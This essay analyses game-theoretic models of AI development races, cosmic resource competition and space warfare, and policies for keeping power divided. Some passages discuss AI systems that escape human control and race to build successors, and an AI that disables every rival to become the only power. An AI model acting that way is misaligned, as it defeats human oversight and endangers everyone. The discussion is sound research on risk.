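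If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past the point where a firm would have no reason to advance further against a rival that had stopped at the same level. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it and stop too. The race also goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had made no progress, since in this model a more advanced rival never makes further progress less attractive.

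The gap between what competitors do and what would be best for both can still be large. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress enlarges a firm's market at a rate of 30 percent a year. If the firm is level with its rival, progress also increases its market share at a rate of 50 percent a year. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows as the technology advances. Together the firms would do best to stop after one year, when the hazard rate reaches 30 percent, because one firm's gain in market share is the other's loss. As competitors they can go on for three and a half years, until the hazard rate reaches 80 percent. Their chance of survival is then 22 percent instead of 78 percent, so h is 71 percent.

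With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the firms' expected profits fall by only 31 percent. They earn money before any disaster, and if they survive, they have better technology than they would have had after one year. The figure for h leaves out both benefits.

### Trust and slow news

A firm may be reluctant to stop if its rival won't find out for a while, because the rival will keep taking its customers and adding to the danger in the meantime. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if neither firm ever stops, disaster comes after a year on average. Racing until then is worth 1.2 years of current profits to each firm, 88 percent less than the 10 years of profits that stopping together immediately is worth. But as long as each firm knows that the other is rational, they can get stuck in this outcome only if detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average.

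Doubts about the rival are much more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, and that it takes two years on average to detect a stop. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give three zones:

| Believed chance that the rival is rational | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects |
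| Above 17% | They can stop at once, and the chance that they race until disaster has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

The upper limit in the last zone is 24 percent if each firm thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is rational, and 4 percent if it thinks the chance is 50 percent. So little trust is needed only because disaster takes just 12 months on average. If the average were 20 months, two rational firms would be sure to race until disaster unless each thought there was at least a 38 percent chance that the other was rational. A somewhat safer technology can therefore require more trust, because it makes racing more tempting.

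Faster detection can make matters worse before it helps. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes years, waiting is very dangerous, so a firm may as well stop as planned. If proof takes only a year, waiting is less dangerous and protects the firm from being the only one to stop, so both firms wait and neither stops. When detection becomes fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

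In the example with disaster a year away on average, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. The firms can stop together if detection takes more than about 28 months. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm does better by stopping first. Inspectors who cut detection time from three years to one would therefore do harm in this case unless they also made the firms trust each other more.

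The model may overstate the benefit of stopping, because existing AI systems could stay dangerous as people go on using them after progress ends. Fudenberg and Koh show that a high but constant danger would then do nothing to stop a race, since stopping wouldn't remove it. Firms would respond only to the additional danger from going further. A greater constant danger could even lengthen the race by leaving firms with less to lose.

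### Pausing and starting again

Real companies can pause and resume. The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In that model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle.

If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and a firm that gets ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels both patterns are stable, so firms that could pace themselves may race only because each expects the other to.

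Firms can sometimes gain from racing. Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race and 2 percent if both keep pace with safety research, and that the firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If racing carries a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, the two options are equally valuable, and at any lower hazard racing is better. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, racing is worth half as much as keeping pace. The loss would reach 90 percent only at a hazard of 74 percent a year. At that level, a firm with a long lead would rather pause unless further progress was extremely profitable.

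Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they release them. The longer a firm can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. A register of what firms have released would miss this kind of cheating, because the dangerous lead would be in systems still used only internally.

### More rivals, and racing at a loss

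The number of competitors also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger portion into speed. They reach AGI sooner, and disaster is more likely when they do. Similarly, in the earlier example with Tullock's formula at r = 1, going from two rivals to ten raises the share of effort that goes into speed from 33 to 47 percent.

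In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power. If each new lab also adds danger, so that four labs are more dangerous than three at the same speed, each lab may slow down when another joins. The total danger still rises with each added lab, at least up to five labs.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, firms with few competitors may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. A credible promise by one firm to be more careful also leads its competitors to slow down. Gan found, however, that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but speed up if it is small.

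Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) works out this logic for two powers. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying AGI costs 10, and there is a 60 percent chance that it is safe. A disaster is worth −200 to each side. Deploying first is then worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 on average. If the other side is about to deploy an equally risky system, waiting is worth −80. Each side therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

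The expected loss from disaster is 80 whether a side leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which of the two a side prefers. Each side wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 16.7, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 150. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If each side lost 400 in a disaster instead of 200, the top of the range would rise to 283, but the bottom would stay at 16.7, so the larger loss would not deter either side.

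Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the exact condition for such a range to exist. When the winner takes everything, any chance of disaster is enough. When the loser gets a share, the expected harm must exceed a minimum. In this example, the minimum is 3.3 if the loser gets 20 percent and 20 if it gets 40 percent. With equal shares, neither side gains from being first and the range disappears.

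Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose a side that waits expects its rival to deploy with probability q, and that nothing is lost if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −80q, which is better than the −30 from deploying first whenever q is below 37.5 percent. A worse disaster does deter such a side. If the disaster's loss is 400, deploying first is worth −110 and waiting −160q, so the side should wait unless it thinks its rival is at least 69 percent likely to deploy. Tan's argument applies best to the last days of a race, after each side has stopped believing that the other might hold back.

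Earlier in the race, a side can still influence that belief. Advocates of racing to AGI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

### Do most race models lose most of the value?

The models above largely bear out Bova's claim about worst cases, but the size of the loss depends on the conditions and on what each model compares racing with:

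| Model | When racing loses more than half | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fierce, closely matched rivals and a very decisive race | Complete safety |
| Gan | A 75 percent chance of disaster, but not 25 percent | Nearly six years of very slow research |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping for good | Great danger and little trust | Stopping together immediately |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pausing | A hazard far above the extra growth from racing | Keeping pace with safety research |
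| Tan | Both sides sure that the other will deploy | Nobody deploying |

Most of the large losses come from models that assume a very dangerous technology, because h can't exceed the chance of disaster in a race. The poll's threshold is a loss of more than 90 percent of the chance of survival, which requires a race with more than a 90 percent chance of disaster. Gan's baseline doesn't reach that even with five labs. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. If that were the danger in a race, h couldn't exceed 10 percent. But the survey figures aren't specific to a rushed race, so the danger in one could be considerably higher.

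People who agree about how companies and states compete can therefore still disagree widely about h, because they may disagree about how dangerous hurried AI development would be and how much safer a few more years would make it. Game theory can't settle either question, but it can explain why rivals might accept a danger they could have avoided together. In these models, rivals often accept it even when they understand it perfectly.

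All of these models also assume that a disaster ruins every competitor, which is reasonable while people control the competing AI systems. But if the competitors are AI systems that have already escaped human control, the disaster that Gan and Tan have in mind has already happened, and it may not have been a loss by the competitors' own values. They could still endanger one another by hastily building successors that they couldn't control, as Gans's paperclip AI feared. In that race, h would depend on whether AI systems are better than people at making their successors safe.

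## Competition for resources beyond Earth

If the competitors survive the race to build advanced AI, a larger race for resources in space may follow. The Sun holds 99.8 percent of the Solar System's mass, and spacecraft could eventually reach roughly 10²² stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. Whatever rivals use up on Earth is negligible by comparison, unless it keeps everyone from leaving. A long-run estimate of the loss therefore depends on how much settlers would use up in racing to reach the stars first and then fighting over them.

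### Hanson's frontier

The best-known argument for expecting heavy waste comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models a wave of settlement that spreads by "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up an industry there and launches more seeds. No police could reach a star before the fastest seeds, so nobody can enforce a claim to it in advance, and each oasis goes to whoever lands first.

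The first settlers may want anything at all. But after many generations, those at the very front will descend from whoever moved outwards fastest, since everyone else will have fallen behind. Let G be the average number of new oases that one oasis's seeds go on to settle:

G = seeds launched / seeds needed for one to survive the trip

While G is above 1 at the front, some settlers can use their surplus to move faster, by leaving sooner with fewer seeds or flying further between stops. They pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1, when the leaders are moving as fast as they can without dying out.

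Suppose a new settlement can build one seed when it lands, and that number doubles every year it stays. Half of the seeds in flight are lost every light-year, the next star is 20 light-years away, and seeds fly at 80 percent of the speed of light. Settlers who stay for 30 years launch about a billion seeds, of which about 1,000 survive, and they advance 20 light-years every 55 years. Settlers who leave after 20 years launch about a million seeds, of which one survives on average, but they advance 20 light-years every 45 years. The second group reaches stars a million light-years away half a million years before the first and finds them all unclaimed.

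Front-runners also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. In Hanson's model, they value a trillion plain seeds no more than a million seeds that penetrate twice as well.

Hanson expected the colonization front to leave behind large quiet regions full of unused resources, so the paper doesn't predict that settlers burn everything, despite its title. The winners in its example leave after 20 years, long before they could use up a star. The resources left behind are lost only if nobody comes back for them. The model also depends on settlers whose values differ or mutate, colonies that make their own decisions, and a journey long enough for selection to take effect.

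### Settlers who can wait

Carl Shulman questioned that last condition in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill their territory with happy people. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts, because they could put off creating these people until there was no territory left to claim. Until then, their probes would only need to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days late.

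The expansion of space puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap matters. In an endless universe, that handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Error-correcting codes could also keep the instructions in the Eudaimonians' probes intact, so the probes wouldn't turn into Locusts on the way.

The Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever burning one star system helped them win more than one. But burning would gain them less as unclaimed stars ran out, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled. In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could do this, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

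The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed to a weakness in this reasoning. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, whereas the Eudaimonians would do so only if the extra speed gained them more than they lost by burning the galaxy. Two civilisations that both want to use galaxies can agree not to burn them, but Locusts have no reason to agree because they want to consume resources. How much this matters depends on how much extra speed burning a galaxy provides.

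### The price of speed

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) works out the physical limits. Launching a probe of mass m at speed v takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) grows without limit as v approaches c. A probe that must stop at its destination also needs fuel to brake, which adds to the mass that has to be launched.

The table applies these formulas to a journey of 2.5 million light-years, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. It ignores the expansion of the universe and assumes the probe has a perfect engine for braking. The unit of energy is what one kilogram of matter would yield if settlers could convert all of it to energy.

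| Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrives behind a light beam by | Energy per kilogram of probe | Energy per kilogram of payload, with braking fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500,000 years | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 278,000 years | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 6.1 | 86 |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 21 | 955 |
| 99.99% | 250 years | 70 | 9,860 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent of light speed takes about 80 more units of energy per kilogram of payload and saves about 253,000 years. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent takes 8,900 more units and saves only 2,250 years. Near the speed of light, each additional nine in the percentage takes about ten times as much energy as the last and cuts an already small delay by nine-tenths.

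Other limits may stop settlers sooner. Dust grains hit a fast probe with explosive force, and the thin gas between stars heats it. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, though a long, thin one could go faster.

If settlers could convert the Sun's whole mass into energy, they could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² reachable stars at 96 percent of light speed. Sandberg concluded that accelerating the probes would take a very small part of the total energy within reach, even at the highest speeds physics might allow.

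### When two groups race

The falling return on speed doesn't by itself stop a race. If the first to land takes a whole galaxy, arriving a day before a rival is worth as much as arriving a million years before. This makes the race an all-pay auction, in which evenly matched rivals may bid up to the full value of the prize.

Unequal rivals should waste much less than equal ones. Sandberg found that if each side can see what the other launches, the richer one always wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places and use its extra resources to make them faster. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer side, because the richer side can do the same. A poorer side that understands this has little reason to launch anything unless it can launch in secret.

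Spending most of one's resources at the start is also a poor way to race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses four-fifths of a solar system to reach a star 200 light-years away in about 240 years. A second group starts with so little that it would need about 360 years to get there directly, but it arrives in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then dashes for the target.

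Once both sides reach the top speed, neither can outrun the other, and extra resources only add more probes. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, so the contest resembles Tullock's raffle. In an online exchange about these races, one commenter modelled two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. The second galaxy is divided in proportion to what each player burns, which leads each to burn a quarter of a galaxy. Together they burn 25 percent of the two galaxies.

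That result depends on the prize being no bigger than what the players already own. Suppose they compete for 100 galaxies instead. Each would now like to burn 25 galaxies but has only half of one, so they burn everything they own and lose one galaxy out of 101, or about 1 percent. They could go on to burn the galaxies they win in order to win more. If every galaxy burned wins m others, and the burning stops when nothing is left to claim, the share of all galaxies burned is about

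1/m

This is half at m = 2, a tenth at m = 10 and a thousandth at m = 1,000. At Hanson's front, where each oasis leads to only one more, settlers who burned their oases completely would leave almost nothing.

The size of the loss depends on how far a single launch can reach. In the exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was optimistic, arguing that a very small fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed, which implies a huge m. The other commenter replied that direct flights might be impractical beyond, say, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, in which case colonies along the way would keep finding new targets worth burning resources for. Sandberg's energy figures support Greenblatt's view, but they don't show how many probes would survive the longest trips or how many spare ones a rival would send.

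### War between galaxies

What settlers do after they land depends on whether others can take their territory. Beren Millidge argued in a November 2025 essay that civilisations in different galaxies mostly can't take each other's territory. He supposed that two equally advanced civilisations each control a whole galaxy, that the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, and that neither civilisation can break the known laws of physics. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a June 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours.

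The first weapon Millidge considered is a laser powered by the stars of an entire galaxy. At 10³⁵ watts, it could blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Millidge and Wiblin both give microseconds, which doesn't fit their own figures.) The beam travels at the speed of light, so the victims would get no warning.

An attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A planet's path is predictable over that time, but a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would, ignoring gravity, end up about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position. An attacker with a beam 300 kilometres in radius would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ shots to cover everywhere the habitat could be. In Millidge's scenario, the defenders therefore leave fixed orbits and live in billions of habitats that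 wander at random.

Solid projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but the light from their launch arrives first. If a projectile travels 2.5 million light-years at 90 percent of light speed, a defender who sees the launch has about 278,000 years to prepare. Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can use lasers to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. Since space is nearly empty, it will then probably hit nothing.

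*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Millidge's case against a third weapon, the invasion fleet of science fiction. The ships have to carry fuel for slowing down, so launching them takes a lot of resources. While they brake, possibly for thousands of years, their exhaust points at the defenders. Any troops who land then face an industry that already occupies the galaxy, while the invaders' own supplies are millions of years away.

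Millidge concluded that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than its attacker, so conquest would use up more resources than it gained. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would end up with more of them if it didn't attack. The exceptions are attackers that hate their neighbours enough to fight at a loss, and victims too young to have prepared.

### Objections to the calculations

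An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to the essay but accepts that its conclusion is probably right. The most important objection is that the laser's opening is far too small. All beams spread out, and they spread faster from a smaller opening. Millidge described openings thousands of kilometres across, but the review estimates that they would need to be 100 billion to 1 trillion kilometres across.

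The review's own formula gives a much smaller number. The laser would need an opening about 10¹¹ metres wide, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to hit a spot 300 kilometres in radius with infrared light at a wavelength of one micrometre. A swarm of solar collectors around a single star could be that wide, but if it had large gaps, most of its light would miss the target. The laser is therefore much harder to build than Millidge suggested, but beam spreading doesn't rule it out.

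The review also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, since their signals travel no faster than light. The delay would prevent quick changes of target but not a barrage planned thousands of years ahead. The review's objection to Millidge's idea of using black holes as shields is stronger, because a black hole's gravity can bend light around the hole and focus it on whatever is hiding behind.

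Another objection is that deflecting a projectile takes much more energy than "nudge" suggests, but it still takes far less than launching one. The review estimates that a defender would need about 10²⁰ joules to push aside a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90 percent of light speed, starting when it is one light-hour away. Launching that projectile took about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. An attacker could try to overwhelm the lasers by timing many projectiles to arrive together, but it would have to supply the launch energy for each one.

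A defender with a million-to-one advantage in energy could hold off a much richer attacker, so the review goes too far in its last major complaint, that Millidge's result is circular because Millidge assumes equally matched civilisations. But a civilisation has this advantage only once it has built its lasers and sensors and spread out its habitats, and humanity has done none of this.

Distance also provides most of the protection. Millidge thought attack and defence would be much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, though defence would keep a small advantage. Near the Earth, attack may have the advantage, because satellites follow predictable paths with no cover and no supply base nearby. Rival AI powers would start in the same solar system, where defence is weakest and where a competitor can take sunlight without attacking, by building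 its collectors closer to the Sun.

### What a strong defence saves

If defence is as strong as Millidge believes, every unclaimed galaxy is open to whoever arrives first, but almost nothing is contestable once settlers have established their defences. Wiblin concludes that few of the universe's resources would go to waste in the long run, and that a land grab lasting a few million years would decide who owned nearly everything.

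Armies could then be tiny. If a weapon is a million times as effective in defence as in attack, the earlier formula for two equal rivals gives each side's share of resources put into arms as only two-millionths.

However, defenders lose resources in other ways. Habitats that keep moving use fuel, and minds that need fast communication work best packed closely together, which makes them easy targets. If spreading out reduced what each galaxy could produce by 10 percent, the universe would lose 10 percent of its value even without a battle. Greenblatt raised the same point as a major argument against his own optimism, because the most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge attacks. This loss counts toward a, the share of resources that goes into competing, even though it isn't spent on weapons.

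A good defence also doesn't protect against weapons that destroy everything. Of these, Greenblatt worries most about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a patch of space changes to a more stable state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If it is possible, someone with few resources might be able to start it anywhere that nobody was watching. Greenblatt put the chance that someone in this universe could start it at around 40 percent, which is not the chance that anyone would. Starting it wins nobody any territory, but a party that could credibly threaten to do so might extract large concessions from everyone else.

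### Greenblatt's 20 percent

The most explicit estimate of the total loss appears in a comment under the talk in which Carlsmith discussed Locusts. Carlsmith had concluded that the best futures would probably require preventing some kinds of competition, at least with civilisations like Locusts, and was sceptical of people who were confident that defence wins in space. Greenblatt replied that the likelihood of defence being dominant "in most respects" was perhaps 80 percent. On that estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average.

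The step from 80 to 20 treats the loss as nothing if defence is dominant and total if it isn't. Other assumptions give other answers:

expected loss = 0.8 × loss if defence is dominant + 0.2 × loss if it isn't

If avoiding attack wasted 10 percent of everything in the first case, and competition destroyed half of everything in the second, the expected loss would be 18 percent. If those losses were 2 and 30 percent instead, the expected loss would be under 8 percent. Settlers would have to lose at least seven-eighths of everything even where defence was dominant for the expected loss to exceed the poll's 90 percent.

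Greenblatt offered the 80 percent as a judgement, without a calculation, and called the question "obviously unclear". He also thought that anyone who found defence too weak, or was still unsure, would need to take serious measures against Locusts. The 20 percent is therefore the loss from doing nothing, and sensible precautions could reduce it. In the later exchange he said he didn't expect strongly Locust-like values to be common.

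His figure also differs slightly from waste as the first section measures it. He counts a galaxy as lost if Locusts burn it just for the sake of burning it, but by that measure it isn't wasted, because its owners wanted to burn it.

### Agreeing on claims before launch

Sandberg warned that settlement under bad rules, or under none, could waste a great deal even though fast probes take few resources. Settlers millions of light-years apart can no longer coordinate, so they need to agree on the rules before they leave. Sandberg was especially worried about settlers who use their resources too early. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe will keep cooling for a very long time, so he suggested that settlers who don't wait could get less computing from their resources by a factor of 10³⁰. That loss would be far larger than any other in this section, but only if settlers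 can't get the same saving sooner, for instance by dumping their waste heat somewhere already cold.

The simplest agreement would divide up the sky before anyone launched. Each party would send probes only to its own region, at whatever speed it preferred, and would not need extra probes to beat a rival. This would save a quarter of all resources in the two-galaxy example, but only 1 percent when the same players compete for 100 galaxies.

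The parties could negotiate slowly and lose little. Sandberg estimates that anything launched now could reach at most about 15 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year, which shrinks the reachable volume by one five-billionth. A thousand years of negotiation would therefore reduce what everyone could have had by about 0.00002 percent, ignoring the fuel that stars burn in the meantime. Waiting may even be better while technology is improving, since on a journey of a billion light-years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the travel speed by a billionth of the speed of light.

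But this holds only if everyone waits. A party that stops to think while its rival launches could lose every galaxy the rival reaches first, and Greenblatt lists this among the ways a race could put more reflective people at a disadvantage. Weaker parties also have more reason to launch early and in secret, because they expect to lose an open race later.

A strong defence makes such cheating harder to undo, because it protects whoever holds a galaxy, including a party with no right to it. If a single self-replicating probe slips out and settles in another party's region, the rightful owner may arrive to find the galaxy too well defended to be worth retaking. The parties would have to catch cheats at launch, while they all still lived around one star and could inspect each other's launch sites. They could also punish a cheat by seizing its property in the Solar System, but this would not deter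 a party willing to give up that property for a galaxy.

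## What the models imply for keeping power divided

To coexist without wasting much, rival AI powers could narrow the gap between winning and losing, put more resources beyond the reach of force, agree to slow down together, or ensure that a bid for total control would probably fail. These measures affect different terms in the formula for the loss, and some undermine one another.

### Sharing the benefits

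A rival has less reason to spend or hurry if the loser still does well. Suppose two equal rivals agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser a share s of the prize. With less to gain from winning, they cut their total spending to

D = r(1 − 2s)/2

Sharing also reduces haste in the earlier race between speed and safety, where it multiplies k by (1 − 2s)/(1 − s). The results for two rivals are:

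| Share promised to the loser | Share of the prize spent, r = 1 | h in a race, r = 1 | h in a race, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 30% | 27% | 79% |
| 40% | 10% | 14% | 63% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A promise of 40 percent removes most of the spending but reduces haste much less when the race is very decisive. Sharing access to the best systems could also reduce haste by lowering r, since a small lead wins fewer customers if everyone can use the same technology.

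States that are behind in AI have the most obvious reason to accept such a deal. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a share of AI technology could persuade them to sign a safety treaty, and leading states might join to gain a larger world market. Under one proposal, an international body would certify states that meet safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works partly this way. It helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons.

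The weakness is that the winner has to hand over the loser's share after it has won. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a possible remedy that Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties, in which each country deposits a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. If a winner could gain 30 by keeping the loser's share, its deposit would have to exceed 30 and be held where the winner couldn't seize it.

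A winner strong enough to take everything could seize any deposit. Rivals could instead exchange company shares or chips while the race is still undecided, but such a winner could confiscate those too. Sharing technology early also strengthens laggards, which can make the race closer. Sharing income mostly avoids this problem.

### Secure claims and better defence

At r = 1, the share of resources that rivals spend on arms is proportional to the contestable share, so halving what they can seize from one another halves their arming. Rivals can reduce the contestable share by agreeing on who owns what, or by defending property well enough that it is too hard to take. Defence needs no agreement. Assadi cites the Andaman Islands, whose hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farming peoples couldn't reach them by sea.

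Computer networks have no such natural barrier, and a little defence may achieve almost nothing there. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random. If each finds one, the defender has a 99 percent chance of missing the one the attacker found. If the attacker finds ten and the defender fixes 90, the attack still succeeds about two times in three. The attacker's chance falls to one in ten only when the defender fixes 99. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019, which suggests that rivals should secure a few vital systems thoroughly before spreading their effort widely.

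Defenders also need time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an AI that tries to disable every potential rival as soon as it can. It ends up as the only power if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the next AI is behind. If preparing an attack takes 30 days, preparing a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second AI has no chance, however good its defences would have been. Faster defences are therefore most useful when the competitors are already close together.

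Strong defence protects bad actors as well as good ones. Beren Millidge pointed out in January 2026 that measures to stop a badly aligned AI from harming people would also stop a well-aligned AI from removing dangerous rivals. But he expected that a population of mostly well-aligned AIs could contain and shut down a single rogue, as societies contain criminals, unless attack was much easier than defence.

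### Common rules and how to check them

A common rule can slow a race whose danger comes from an accident, but better defences don't. In Gan's baseline, such a rule cuts the chance of disaster from 75 percent to under 6 percent. The difficulty is that each competitor has to believe the others will obey it.

How confident each state must be that the other will hold back depends on what it would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with the only superintelligence project would still be in great danger, both from its rivals and from the superintelligence itself. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two payoffs, since their argument requires that a state do better by racing if its rival races.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability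 q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so it should hold back if q is above 11 percent.

A larger payoff from racing alone raises that threshold. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival wouldn't race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. Advocates of racing and advocates of a treaty can therefore agree on the game theory and disagree only about how good victory would be.

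Fear of a rival can also outweigh a danger that a state fully recognises. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, but it would hold back if inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10 percent.

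Inspections have to reveal enough to build trust without exposing military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify this trade-off as the main reason arms control treaties are so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology is easiest to control if inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and if it isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep its military computing somewhere else. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could reveal some of what satellites can't detect.

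But Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspectors' tools can also be rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look sound to experts while secretly approving fakes, and the winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material. Rivals that jointly write software to monitor AI would face the same kind of sabotage from much better programmers.

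Imperfect checks may be enough when the required level of trust is low, although Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection without more trust can prolong a race. Rules can also work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Agreements on AI would be harder to enforce, because an extra training run is harder to see than a boat in the wrong place and could do far more damage.

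### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armies want the abilities that would trigger one. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the world, its rivals are in danger whether or not it keeps control of the AI, so they have reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

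The threats escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the rival's training data or the model itself. It would then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is close to the current situation, since nobody can yet defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

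Suppose a bid for dominance costs 20 and has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Without interference, the bid yields an average net gain of 40. Sabotage makes it unprofitable if it works more than two-thirds of the time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a system of deterrence through sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them.

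Better defences weaken deterrence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a well-defended side might have been tempted to strike first. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. A secure data centre is harder to seize, but it gives its owner a safe place to prepare a bid for dominance.

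If AI companies become very good at stopping hackers and spies, missiles will be the only way left for a state to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Against racing to AGI* describes that situation as dangerously unstable, but also notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up. It is reasonable both to doubt that a state would carry out its threat to strike and to fear that it might. States have reasons not to fight a preventive war over AI, but according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

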